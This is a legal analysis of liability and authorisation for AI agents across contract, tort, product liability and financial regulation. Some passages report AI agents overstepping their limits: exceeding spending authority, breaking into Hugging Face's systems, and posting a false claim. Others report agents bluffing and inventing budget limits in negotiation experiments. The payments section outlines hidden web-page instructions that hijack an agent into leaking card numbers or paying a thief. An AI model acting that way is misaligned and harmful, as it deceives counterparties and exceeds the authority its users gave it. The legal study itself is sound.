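In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered automated trades that had gone badly wrong. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing offers on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which stopped receiving outside prices. Few offers were left on the exchange. Quoine's system then wrongly calculated that two customers might be unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

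That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, so that the software could keep running when there were too few other offers. The market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades, at around 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

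Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, this defence generally requires that the other side knew about the mistake, or should have known and acted unconscionably. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from when he wrote the program until the contracts formed. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to protect B2C2 from unexpected events, and the majority agreed. It also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

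Jonathan Mance dissented and would have let the trades be reversed. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and thought it made little sense to ask what Boonen had foreseen months earlier. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. That was easy to answer in this case, because Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

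The majority's reasoning depends on the programs being deterministic, which means the same input always produces the same output. A programmer who sets a price of 10 bitcoin can explain why, but the developer of a general-purpose model has usually never considered, for example, the price of flour. The court also counted what the person running the program knew, which may be a better guide for AI agents. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses non-deterministic systems, which *Quoine* left undecided. Mance's test would be much easier to apply to these systems because it doesn't depend on what anyone knew when building the software.

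### Shopping agents in court

The best-known American case on AI shopping agents is about access, not contracts. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, an AI agent that logged in to customers' Amazon accounts and bought things at their direction. A district court ruled for Amazon at a preliminary stage in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed that summer. It held that the person who directs an AI agent into a password-protected site is the one responsible for the access, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026).

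This fits the view of software as the user's tool, but a court could hold a customer responsible for a login and still find that she never authorised a particular purchase. Before the appeal ruling, Frankfurt Kurnit wrote that the question of when a consumer's AI agent binds her was unsettled. It expected the answer to depend on the authority she gave, what her setup led sellers to believe, and what confirmations the software required.

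### The flour order under each rule

Suppose the baker usually orders about 2,000 dollars of flour a month. The seller's website automatically accepts the 50,000-dollar order at the normal price. The baker discovers the order when the flour is delivered and immediately offers to send it all back.

| Rule | What decides the case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| US electronic-agent statutes | Whether the order was the baker's act | She owes 50,000 dollars unless the law of mistake releases her. |
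| UN model law without article 8 | Who used the system to place the order | She owes 50,000 dollars, with the same exception. |
| UN model law with article 8 | Whether the seller should have known that she didn't expect the order | She owes nothing if the jump in size should have warned the seller. |
| Actual and apparent authority | What she led the seller to believe | She owes 50,000 dollars if the seller's belief was reasonable, and otherwise nothing. |
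| Ratification | Whether she knowingly keeps the flour | She has not ratified the order, because she offered to return it. |
| Singapore majority's test for mistake | What the people behind the seller's software knew and intended | She owes 50,000 dollars. |
| Mance's test for mistake | Whether a reasonable merchant who saw the order would have known it was an error | She probably owes 50,000 dollars, since a growing bakery might place such an order. |

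The American law of mistake is somewhat more favourable to the baker than the Singapore majority's test. She could cancel the deal if she was wrong about one of its basic assumptions, the mistake had a serious effect, and the seller had reason to know of it. But she couldn't cancel if she had taken on the risk herself, and a court might well decide that she did so by letting software spend money unsupervised.

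The results differ mainly because a tool's user is bound unless they have an excuse, while under agency law the seller has to prove the agent's authority. The user usually owes the whole price or nothing, and none of the rules leads to the Roman compromise of 5,000 dollars plus the value of any extra flour used.

There is a good case for putting the risk on the baker. She chose the AI agent, benefits from it and could have given it a payment card with a low limit. The seller could not see her instructions. Even a bank may see what an AI agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). Rules on unauthorised card payments may then shift the loss away from whoever bears it under contract law.

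The seller's position is weaker if it could easily have checked the order. A phone call is little trouble when 50,000 dollars of flour is at stake, and an order 25 times the usual size is a good reason to make one. If AI agents start sending machine-readable spending limits with their orders, a seller that ignores the limit would find it hard to argue that its belief in the agent's authority was reasonable. The baker could then win under the existing rules on apparent authority, and under article 8 where a legislature has adopted it.

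## Who is liable when an AI agent causes harm?

The flour seller can sue on a contract. Its rival, which the AI agent made a false claim about, has no contract with the baker or the companies behind her software. It has to rely on tort law, the rules on when one person must compensate another for harm. The rival could argue that a business is vicariously liable for its software, as it would be for an employee. Otherwise it has three main grounds for a claim.

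| Ground | What the victim must prove | Usual defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed the victim a duty of care and was careless, and this caused a foreseeable kind of harm. | Anyone whose carelessness contributed, including the user |
| Product liability | The product had a defect, and the defect caused the harm. | The companies that made or sold it |
| Strict liability | The defendant kept a dangerous thing or carried on a dangerous activity, and it caused the harm. | The keeper or operator |

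Lawyers often call product liability strict too, since the victim does not always have to prove that the maker was careless. But she still has to prove that the product was defective, whereas the victim of an escaped tiger has no defect to prove.

Courts compensate people for physical injuries much more readily than for lost money. Suppose the baker's AI agent also controls her ovens. One night it heats an oven early to save time and starts a fire that injures the tenant upstairs. The tenant has a better case than the rival under almost every rule.

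### Negligence

The tenant could argue that a careful baker wouldn't let software run ovens in an empty building. She could also argue that the deployer should have built in an automatic cut-off, or that the developer should have warned deployers about a known weakness in its model. Each argument requires evidence of what a careful person or company would have done, but there is little settled practice on how much testing or supervision an AI agent needs.

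Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. Defendants will often argue that nobody could have predicted what the AI agent did, but this defence is weaker when the kind of harm was foreseeable. For example, fire is an obvious risk of an unattended oven, whatever caused the software to turn it on. The defence would be much stronger if the oven software had opened a bank account in the tenant's name, because that is not an obvious risk of letting software control an oven.

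Causation may be the hardest part to prove. American cybersecurity agencies have warned, in guidance summarised by Baker McKenzie, that AI agents make it difficult to trace responsibility for decisions. A mistake could have come from the model's training, the deployer's hidden instructions, the user's request or a web page the agent read. Since most AI agents are non-deterministic, repeating the request may not reproduce the mistake. The defendants also hold most of the records. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to keep evidence of permissions, testing and approval steps so that they can show they supervised the software reasonably.

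In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI can't argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule is in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the legislature passed as Assembly Bill 316. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The rule applies to a business that uses AI software as well as to the companies that developed or modified it.

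The statute changes less than it may appear to, because defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. An analysis for the California Legislature notes that senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences remained. A deployer can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen what the AI would do. The two arguments are nearly the same, except that the second requires evidence about what the deployer knew and tested. The tenant must still prove that someone was careless or sold a defective product, since, as Lee and colleagues point out, the statute doesn't create strict liability.

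### Product liability in the United States

American law recognises defects in a product's manufacture, design, and instructions or warnings. A claim about an AI agent will usually concern its design or warnings. To prove a design defect, the victim generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. This is fairly easy to show for safeguards around the model, such as an oven cut-off or a rule that a human must approve every public post, but it is much harder to show that different training would have prevented a particular mistake.

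American courts have traditionally treated software as information or a service rather than a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to a mushroom encyclopedia whose readers had fallen seriously ill. In 2020 another refused to apply it to a risk-assessment tool that judges used.

In 2026 Gervais and Nay argued in *The Phantom Agent* that courts were moving away from this position. Their main example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son became attached to a chatbot and killed himself. A federal court in Florida let several claims proceed, including some about the chatbot's design. Lee and colleagues caution that this early ruling did not decide who was right.

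In such cases courts distinguish between how software behaves and the statements it produces. The tenant's claim fits product liability well because it concerns an oven. The rival is objecting to a sentence, so its claim looks much more like the one over the mushroom encyclopedia. The rival has also lost only money, and American product liability law generally leaves purely financial losses to contract law and other torts.

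### The European Union's product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), establishes that software is a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May.) The only software it exempts is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

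A company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, even if another company made it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that this covers a firm selling an AI agent under its own brand. The tenant could therefore sue the deployer without showing who trained the model. She could also sue the developer if the model was a defective component. She can claim the full amount from any liable company, which can then seek contributions from the others. None of them can limit by contract what it owes her.

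A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects it. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but she gets considerable help:

- Once she has made a plausible case, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes a defect.
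- The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

Defendants can rebut these presumptions. They can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. AI companies will probably rely on this defence often, because nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its outputs. It may not help much when ordinary testing would have revealed the defect, even if nobody could explain it. A manufacturer normally isn't liable for defects that arise after the sale, but it remains liable if they come from software updates under its control or from its failure to supply necessary safety updates. This matters for AI agents because deployers can change them at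 any time.

The directive protects only human beings, and covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property or data used only for work. The tenant could recover for her burns and furniture, but the baker couldn't recover for her ovens or for the 50,000 dollars of flour. ActuIA contrasts the rules on injury with the position of JPMorgan's customers, who bear the losses that the bank's AI agent causes.

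There is also a gap for accidents before release, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Liability may therefore not cover harm from an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers during a test. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes incidents during testing as part of the reason for renewed calls for liability rules.

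National legislatures must also transpose the directive (put it into their own law) by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Until a country transposes the directive, people there generally can't enforce it against a private company. National laws will still differ in some ways after transposition. Finland won't allow the defence based on scientific knowledge, and both Finland and Sweden have proposed making it easier for victims to benefit from the presumption for complex cases.

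### The directive that Europe dropped

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty of care, a court could in some cases have presumed that this fault caused the AI system's output. Both companies and individuals could have used the directive, and it would have covered any kind of damage that national law recognised. It could therefore have helped the rival supplier, which gets nothing under the product rules, but only if the rival first proved fault.

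The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In an October 2026 debate, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted the rules to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act. The Act mainly regulates what companies must do before harm occurs, and it doesn't give the rival a claim for lost sales.

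### Britain

According to the law firm CMS, Northern Ireland must implement the revised product directive by the same deadline as EU countries. The rest of the United Kingdom still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows Europe's older rules and does not make clear whether standalone software is a product. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, has taken on a review of product liability.

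In a 2025 discussion paper on AI, the Law Commission raised the possibility of liability gaps, where an AI system causes harm and no person is responsible. It mentioned giving some AI systems legal personality as a possible but radical response. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, was more conservative in a draft statement in early 2026. It considered that AI has no legal personality in English law and that claimants can use existing rules, such as negligence, against the people and companies involved.

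### Strict liability

Someone who keeps a tiger is liable if it mauls a neighbour, however secure the cage was. American law has similar strict liability rules for pets that their owners know to be dangerous, and for activities such as blasting. If this approach were applied to AI agents, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Companies would also have a reason to consider whether to release an agent at all, as well as how carefully to build it.

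Ordinary AI agents don't fit the existing categories well, but a law could single out the most dangerous systems. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. He did so after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026.

An AI agent's keeper is also harder to identify. A tiger usually has one keeper, but the user, deployer and developer each control part of what an AI agent does. Strict liability for users would make a small bakery pay for harm caused by software it can't inspect. If developers were strictly liable instead, they would have to pay for harm from uses they never chose, although they could pass the cost on in their prices. Under either rule, victims would have to prove that the AI agent caused the harm.

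The older article *Machines Without Principals* accepts that people who help shape a machine's decisions may be liable for the harm it causes, but treats fully autonomous machines as a different case that may need new rules. Gervais and Nay think it will often be unrealistic to prove a specific careless act. They suggest alternatives including compulsory insurance and shared compensation funds, though they don't propose strict liability for every AI agent.

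### When the law asks about intent

Some claims depend on what the defendant knew or wanted. Fraud requires a person who knows that a statement is false or doesn't care whether it is true. An American politician who sues for defamation has to prove much the same thing, called "actual malice". If an AI agent makes a false statement and no person behind it knew the statement was false, such a claim could fail even though it would have succeeded against a human employee who told the same lie.

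Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose using objective standards, as courts already do in negligence, where a driver who does her best is still liable if a reasonable driver would have braked. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires a human to have acted knowingly or recklessly, courts would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Where the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of people who manage others' money, using software wouldn't lower the standard.

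One argument is that the law protects honest mistakes mainly for the sake of human freedom. People who fear being sued for an innocent error may keep quiet about things the public should know. Software has no such fear, so on this argument it doesn't need the same protection.

But the companies that design the software can fear lawsuits. A developer liable for careless falsehoods about politicians may train its model to avoid even true criticism of them. Ayres and Balkin consider the interests of readers, and reply that courts don't excuse a malicious human speaker just because people wanted to hear the speech. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because their standard would also apply to statements that nobody made maliciously.

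*Law-Following AI* questions the more basic assumption that the law must always address its commands to humans. If AI agents can understand and follow legal rules, lawmakers could also impose duties on the software itself. Ayres and Balkin's approach is compatible with this, since a company could still be liable when its AI agent breached the agent's own duties.

Gervais and Nay think the law can treat some AI conduct as intentional without deciding whether a machine has a mind. They separate three questions:

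- Status is whether something is a legal person with rights.
- Attribution is whose act or intention the law takes something to be.
- Governance is how society manages the risk, through liability, regulation and insurance.

A company has no mind either, but courts convict companies of crimes by attributing employees' knowledge to them. In the same way, Gervais and Nay would attribute an AI agent's conduct to the people and companies behind it, and leave its status alone. They suggest that courts consider five factors in deciding whether to treat the conduct as intentional:

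- how far the AI agent chose its own methods
- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- whether its designers encouraged people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is, for example because children use it

They also ran two experiments, which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, largely designed and carried out. In 50 trials, an AI agent had to build a small web server despite deliberately introduced problems such as missing software and corrupted settings. It sometimes gave up, but never switched to an easier goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, AI agents bluffed without being told to, for example by inventing budget limits.

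The negotiations are more useful evidence for a court than the server experiment. A company that knows AI agents bluff can't easily claim that its own agent's deception of a customer was an unforeseeable accident. Gervais and Nay argue that releasing such a system without safeguards could sometimes be reckless, and that a company shouldn't escape liability by refusing to test it. The server experiment suggests only that an AI agent that persists in a task may be pursuing a goal, which doesn't show that it knows a particular sentence is false.

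Gervais and Nay argue that a court can attribute intent to software for one purpose, such as a tort claim, without giving the software any rights or making it liable. They are replying to the objection that treating software as having intentions effectively makes it a legal person. Their reply is convincing because the company pays under their scheme.

The factors are more doubtful. Autonomy and persistence are plausible signs of purpose, but opacity isn't, since a fault in an oven can also be hard to explain. Opacity is a good reason to make the defendant produce evidence, but not to infer intent. The factors also have no assigned weights, and Lee and colleagues note that they aren't yet part of any recognised legal test.

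The factors also don't settle who has the intention. Gervais and Nay say that responsibility should follow what each party controls, which is sensible but leaves most of the decision to the judge. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose another legal fiction for tracing culpability through AI systems that aren't legal persons.

Criminal law is less flexible, because punishing someone for a crime she never intended is harder to justify than making her pay compensation. Gervais and Nay would reserve it, as a last resort, for people who knowingly create serious risks. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409*, which directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. According to the White House text, this includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" for a criminal or unlawful purpose. The order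 relies on existing statutes on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, which generally require knowledge or intent. It is aimed at hackers who use AI agents, and would be hard to apply to a baker whose software logged in to a wholesale site without her knowledge.

### The false claim about the rival

Suppose the AI agent posted on a trade forum that the rival's flour had failed a safety inspection. Under American law, the post may be defamation if it attacks how the company conducts its business, and the rival would usually have to prove at least carelessness. If the post only attacks the flour, it may be injurious falsehood, and the rival would generally have to prove lost sales and that the speaker knew the claim was false or didn't care whether it was true. The problem of intent could therefore decide this case.

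Ayres and Balkin think that people who publish a model's output should take reasonable steps to check it. But they have in mind someone who reads the output and decides to post it, and the baker never saw the post. The rival could therefore fault only her decision to let the program post at all. Its case would be much stronger if it told her about the post and she left it up.

The rival's best claim is probably against the company that deployed the AI agent, because it gave the agent the ability to post and could have required the baker's approval first. It also wrote the hidden instructions, which may have favoured the flour seller. Ayres and Balkin compare a careless AI company to the maker of a badly designed product, not to a careless journalist. They would expect such a company to test for false statements, filter them, fix new problems and warn users, but a warning wouldn't excuse a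 bad design.

Ayres and Balkin would apply similar duties to the **developer**, the company that trained the model, including care in choosing the training data. But the developer can answer that it sold a general-purpose model and that the deployer decided to let it post. An early case also favours developers. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after a journalist received a ChatGPT answer that falsely described Walters as accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the answer and partly because Walters hadn't shown that the company was careless. The rival's case is stronger on the first point, because customers who saw the AI agent's post may well have believed it.

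The forum is probably not liable, because Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, generally protects websites from liability for what others post on them. Gervais and Nay argue that this protection is much weaker for a company whose own system writes the text.

In California, none of these defendants could argue that the AI agent acted autonomously, but each could blame the others. In the EU, the rival would have to use national law on defamation or unfair competition. English libel law would suit the rival better in one respect, because claimants generally don't have to prove carelessness. But a company has to show serious financial loss, and the court would still have to decide which of the three defendants had published the post.

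### When there is nobody to pay

All these claims assume that the rival can find a defendant with money. It may know only the name of a forum account. Even under a court order, the forum might have only a false name and the address of a rented server to hand over. Alexander and colleagues cite a literature on the "responsibility gap", the difference between how the law assigns responsibility for AI systems and how people think it should. A missing defendant is a more practical problem, since it can arise even when the law is clear about who owes the money.

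If someone is injured and the manufacturer is outside the European Union, the EU's product rules let the victim sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If she can't identify a responsible company within the EU, she can ask a distributor to name one or its own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces. These rules don't help if a hobbyist built the AI agent from free software and gave it away, or if the victim can't find anyone in the supply chain.

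If the defendant is a foreign company, a US court must first have authority over it, and a court in the company's own country may then have to enforce the judgment. A rival that sues over lost sales might spend more on this than it lost.

Stricter liability doesn't help victims if the liable party can't pay. It may even encourage a firm to put a risky AI agent in a subsidiary with few assets. Compulsory insurance would reduce that problem, but only for operators who buy it. Many countries compensate victims of uninsured and untraced drivers through a fund that other motorists' insurers finance, and a levy on AI companies could work in a similar way. The EU directive allows but doesn't require countries to set up schemes like this, preferably without public money, for victims of defective products when there is no liable company or it can't pay. Such a scheme could compensate the tenant for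 her burns, but not the rival for its lost orders, which the directive doesn't count as damage.

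## How does finance identify and authorise those who trade and pay?

A bank has to identify a customer before it opens an account, whereas a trade forum may let anyone post under a false name. An AI agent's spending is therefore usually easier to trace to a person or company than its posts are. The main exception is cryptocurrency, because a person or a program can create a wallet without giving a name.

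### Who is behind an account

Under US anti-money-laundering rules, a bank must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, and verify enough of this to be reasonably sure who the customer is. It must then monitor the account for suspicious payments.

If the customer is a company, the bank also identifies its beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control it. The American rule covers anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company, plus one person who runs it, such as the chief executive. If another company holds the shares, the bank has to trace the ownership back to humans. An AI agent can't appear on the form because it has no date of birth and can't own shares. A company managed day to day by an AI agent would still have to name a human in charge, who might know very little about its business.

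Sometimes a bank or broker can't identify the clients behind an account. An omnibus account held for a foreign financial institution, for example, pools the money of many clients, and the American broker may not know who they are. Almazora (2026), in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American regulator of securities markets, will examine these accounts.

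These checks also establish who owns an account, but not who is using it. Anyone with the customer's password and phone, including her husband or her AI agent, looks like the customer.

Firms that trade in financial markets also have a Legal Entity Identifier. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out which of its many companies owed what to whom, and governments then backed a single worldwide code. The code has 20 characters and is linked to a public record of the firm's legal name, address and parent company. The issuer checks the record against sources such as company registers, and the firm has to renew it every year. In the EU, an investment firm generally can't trade for a company that lacks a code. Having a code doesn't authorise a firm to trade. An AI agent can't obtain a code because it isn't a legal entity.

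Finance uses licences to authorise people. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body supervised by the SEC, oversees about 3,200 brokerages and more than 639,000 registered representatives, who deal with customers on a brokerage's behalf. Representatives have to pass exams and disclose any criminal or disciplinary record, and FINRA can ban them from the industry. A current AI model could probably pass the exams, but a ban would have little effect on a program that someone could copy and run under another name.

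### How markets handle trading programs

Programs already place most orders on large stock exchanges, but they are not licensed themselves. The firm that runs a program is responsible for it, and regulators have added duties for the people who build it. Since 2017 FINRA has required employees of its member firms to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm, or if they supervise that work day to day.

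This is harder to apply to an AI agent that works out its own trading strategy. A brokerage could register the employee who set up the agent, but she may not have designed the strategy in any ordinary sense. The people who trained the model work for another company that FINRA's rules don't cover.

The EU's MiFID II rules, which took effect in 2018, require firms to test their trading algorithms, tell regulators they use them, and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. A firm also gives each algorithm its own code. When the firm reports a trade, it must give its Legal Entity Identifier and identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and the one that carried it out. A regulator investigating a crash can therefore follow one algorithm's trades across several markets and know which firm to contact. The code gives the algorithm no rights or duties. The system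 also relies on firms being able to tell one algorithm from another, which may be difficult if an AI agent rewrites its strategy daily.

American regulators put more weight on limits. Some brokers used to let clients send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million* explains that the rule is meant to protect other market participants as well as the broker's finances.

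### Knight Capital

The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares. According to the SEC (2013), Knight moved a section of code in 2005 in its router, the program that sent customers' orders to the market, and broke a function that it no longer meant to use but had left in place. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code in the router incorrectly, so that certain orders would trigger the broken function.

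On 1 August the market opened and the router began sending orders without recognising when they had been filled. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, and Knight traded over 397 million shares. According to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News, Knight ended up with about 3.5 billion dollars of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about 3.15 billion dollars of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than 460 million dollars. A group of investors saved the firm from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a competitor, Getco, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

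Before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC objected mainly to missing controls. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those going in, and it hadn't connected the account that received the trades to any automatic limit on the firm's total exposure.

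The SEC didn't have to attribute intent to the router or decide whether anyone could have foreseen how a function from 2005 would behave. This makes the rule a promising model for AI agents, whose mistakes are also hard to predict. But a limit on size or total exposure stops only the kind of error that the firm thought to measure. An AI agent could make thousands of small, bad trades within its limits and pass every check. Knight's penalty was less than 3 per cent of what it lost on its own trades, so a firm whose AI agent mostly harmed other people would have much less reason to be careful unless the penalties were larger.

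### AI agents that trade for customers

In May 2026 the brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents from other companies to its trading platform. According to The Information, Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for their AI agents by early July. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) explains that the AI agent can see the balances and order history in all of a customer's accounts but can trade only in a separate one, with money she has put there. The arrangement resembles the fund that a Roman slave managed for an owner, because the customer normally can't lose more than she has set aside, as long as the AI agent can't trade with borrowed money.

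Under Robinhood's terms, the AI agent's decisions count as the customer's, and the customer bears all the risk. LexBlog points out that such terms don't settle who needs a licence. Anyone in the business of giving investment advice for pay generally has to register as an adviser. If an AI agent's recommendations count as advice, the adviser could be its developer, the platform, or a firm that licenses the software to customers. The rules on market manipulation raise the problem of intent again. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order with the intention of cancelling it. If an AI agent cancels an order on its own, it is unclear whose intention counts.

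In June 2026 seven Democratic members of Congress, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), sent the SEC 13 questions about these services and requested answers by 31 July. They asked when an AI agent or its developer would have to register, and whether a customer's choice to use an agent relieves the broker of any duties. They also worried that AI agents trained on similar data might all sell at once. The blogger elmerdata.ai (2026) could find no public reply by mid-August.

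Speaking about AI more generally in May, SEC chairman Paul Atkins rejected the idea that it needs an entirely new set of rules and maintained that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" (Atkins, 2026, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). That is clear enough for a brokerage that runs its own AI agent, but less helpful for Robinhood's service, because Robinhood can reply that the customer deployed the agent and Robinhood only supplied the connection. Another SEC official, Brian Daly, has said that regulators may ask, among other questions, whether a model would have to register as an investment adviser, according to Mondaq's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue*.

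FINRA has been more specific about brokerages' own AI agents. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warned that AI agents might exceed the authority a user intended to give them and that their work could be hard to audit, but it mostly left firms to choose their own controls. A year later, according to Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026), FINRA suggested giving AI agents no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. It also recommended keeping detailed logs and deciding clearly who can shut an agent down.

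A brokerage that followed this advice would keep its own AI agents out of the kind of system Robinhood has opened to its customers' agents. This makes some sense, because a brokerage's agent might have access to every customer's money, while a customer's agent has access only to that customer's.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI, including AI agents. Banks and other financial firms would have to keep an inventory of their AI systems, and their boards and senior managers would be responsible for the risks. Like the American regulators, the Authority regulates the firm and gives the software no status of its own.

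### When a payment is unauthorised

American banks have to refund many payments that a customer didn't authorise. For debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, the rules are in Regulation E, which implements a statute from 1978. As Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) quotes it, an unauthorised transfer is one that someone other than the consumer starts "without actual authority" and that brings the consumer no benefit. If a thief takes her card, the amount she can lose depends on how quickly she tells the bank:

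- She loses at most 50 dollars if she reports the loss within two business days of discovering it.
- She can lose up to 500 dollars if she takes longer.
- She has 60 days to report unauthorised transfers that appear on a statement. After that there is no limit on her liability for later transfers that an earlier report would have prevented.

If a thief copies a card number but the cardholder still has the card, the first two limits don't apply, and she owes nothing as long as she reports the theft within the 60 days.

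A bank doesn't have to refund a customer for a transfer made by someone she gave her card or password to. If she lends her card to a friend to buy lunch and he buys a television, she is liable for the television and anything else he buys until she tells the bank that he no longer has her permission.

Lawyers disagree about how far this covers AI agents. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the position between customers and banks is largely settled, because someone who hands over her credentials is responsible for what follows, whether the recipient is a human or an AI. But Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warned that AI agents could dramatically increase what banks have to refund. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, called the 1978 statute's application to AI agents uncertain.

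The exception is hard to apply partly because it concerns credentials given to a "person", which means a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A bank can make a good case either that the consumer made the payment herself, using software as a tool, or that she gave her credentials to the company that runs the software. She bears the loss either way, so Goodwin is probably right about an AI agent that overspends or misunderstands its instructions.

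Fraud is harder to classify. A thief might hide instructions on a web page that make an AI agent reveal a card number, which the thief then uses. That looks like ordinary card theft, so the bank would probably have to refund the consumer. The instructions could also make the agent send money directly to the thief. American law generally treats a payment as authorised if a consumer is tricked into sending it herself, and a bank would argue that the same rule applies when her agent is tricked. She could reply that she never gave anyone authority to pay a thief and got nothing in return. It isn't clear under Regulation E who is right, and the sums could be large if one web page deceives many agents.

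Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z, which limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to 50 dollars. But a payment counts as authorised if the person making it had apparent authority, so a cardholder can be liable for a payment by an AI agent that went beyond her instructions. Consumers can also dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects some to use this right just because they dislike what the AI agent chose, and notes that the merchant usually bears the loss.

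The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes both rules. In January 2025 it proposed guidance on how Regulation E applies to newer ways of paying. Payments Dive described the guidance as an attempt to reinforce consumers' right to dispute errors. The proposal didn't deal with AI agents, and the CFPB withdrew it that May.

### The British approach

Britain protects customers more strongly. A customer generally loses no more than £35 to an unauthorised payment, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A record that the right credentials were used isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer consented. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, therefore sees the central issue as how to tell when an AI agent's payment has exceeded the payer's authority.

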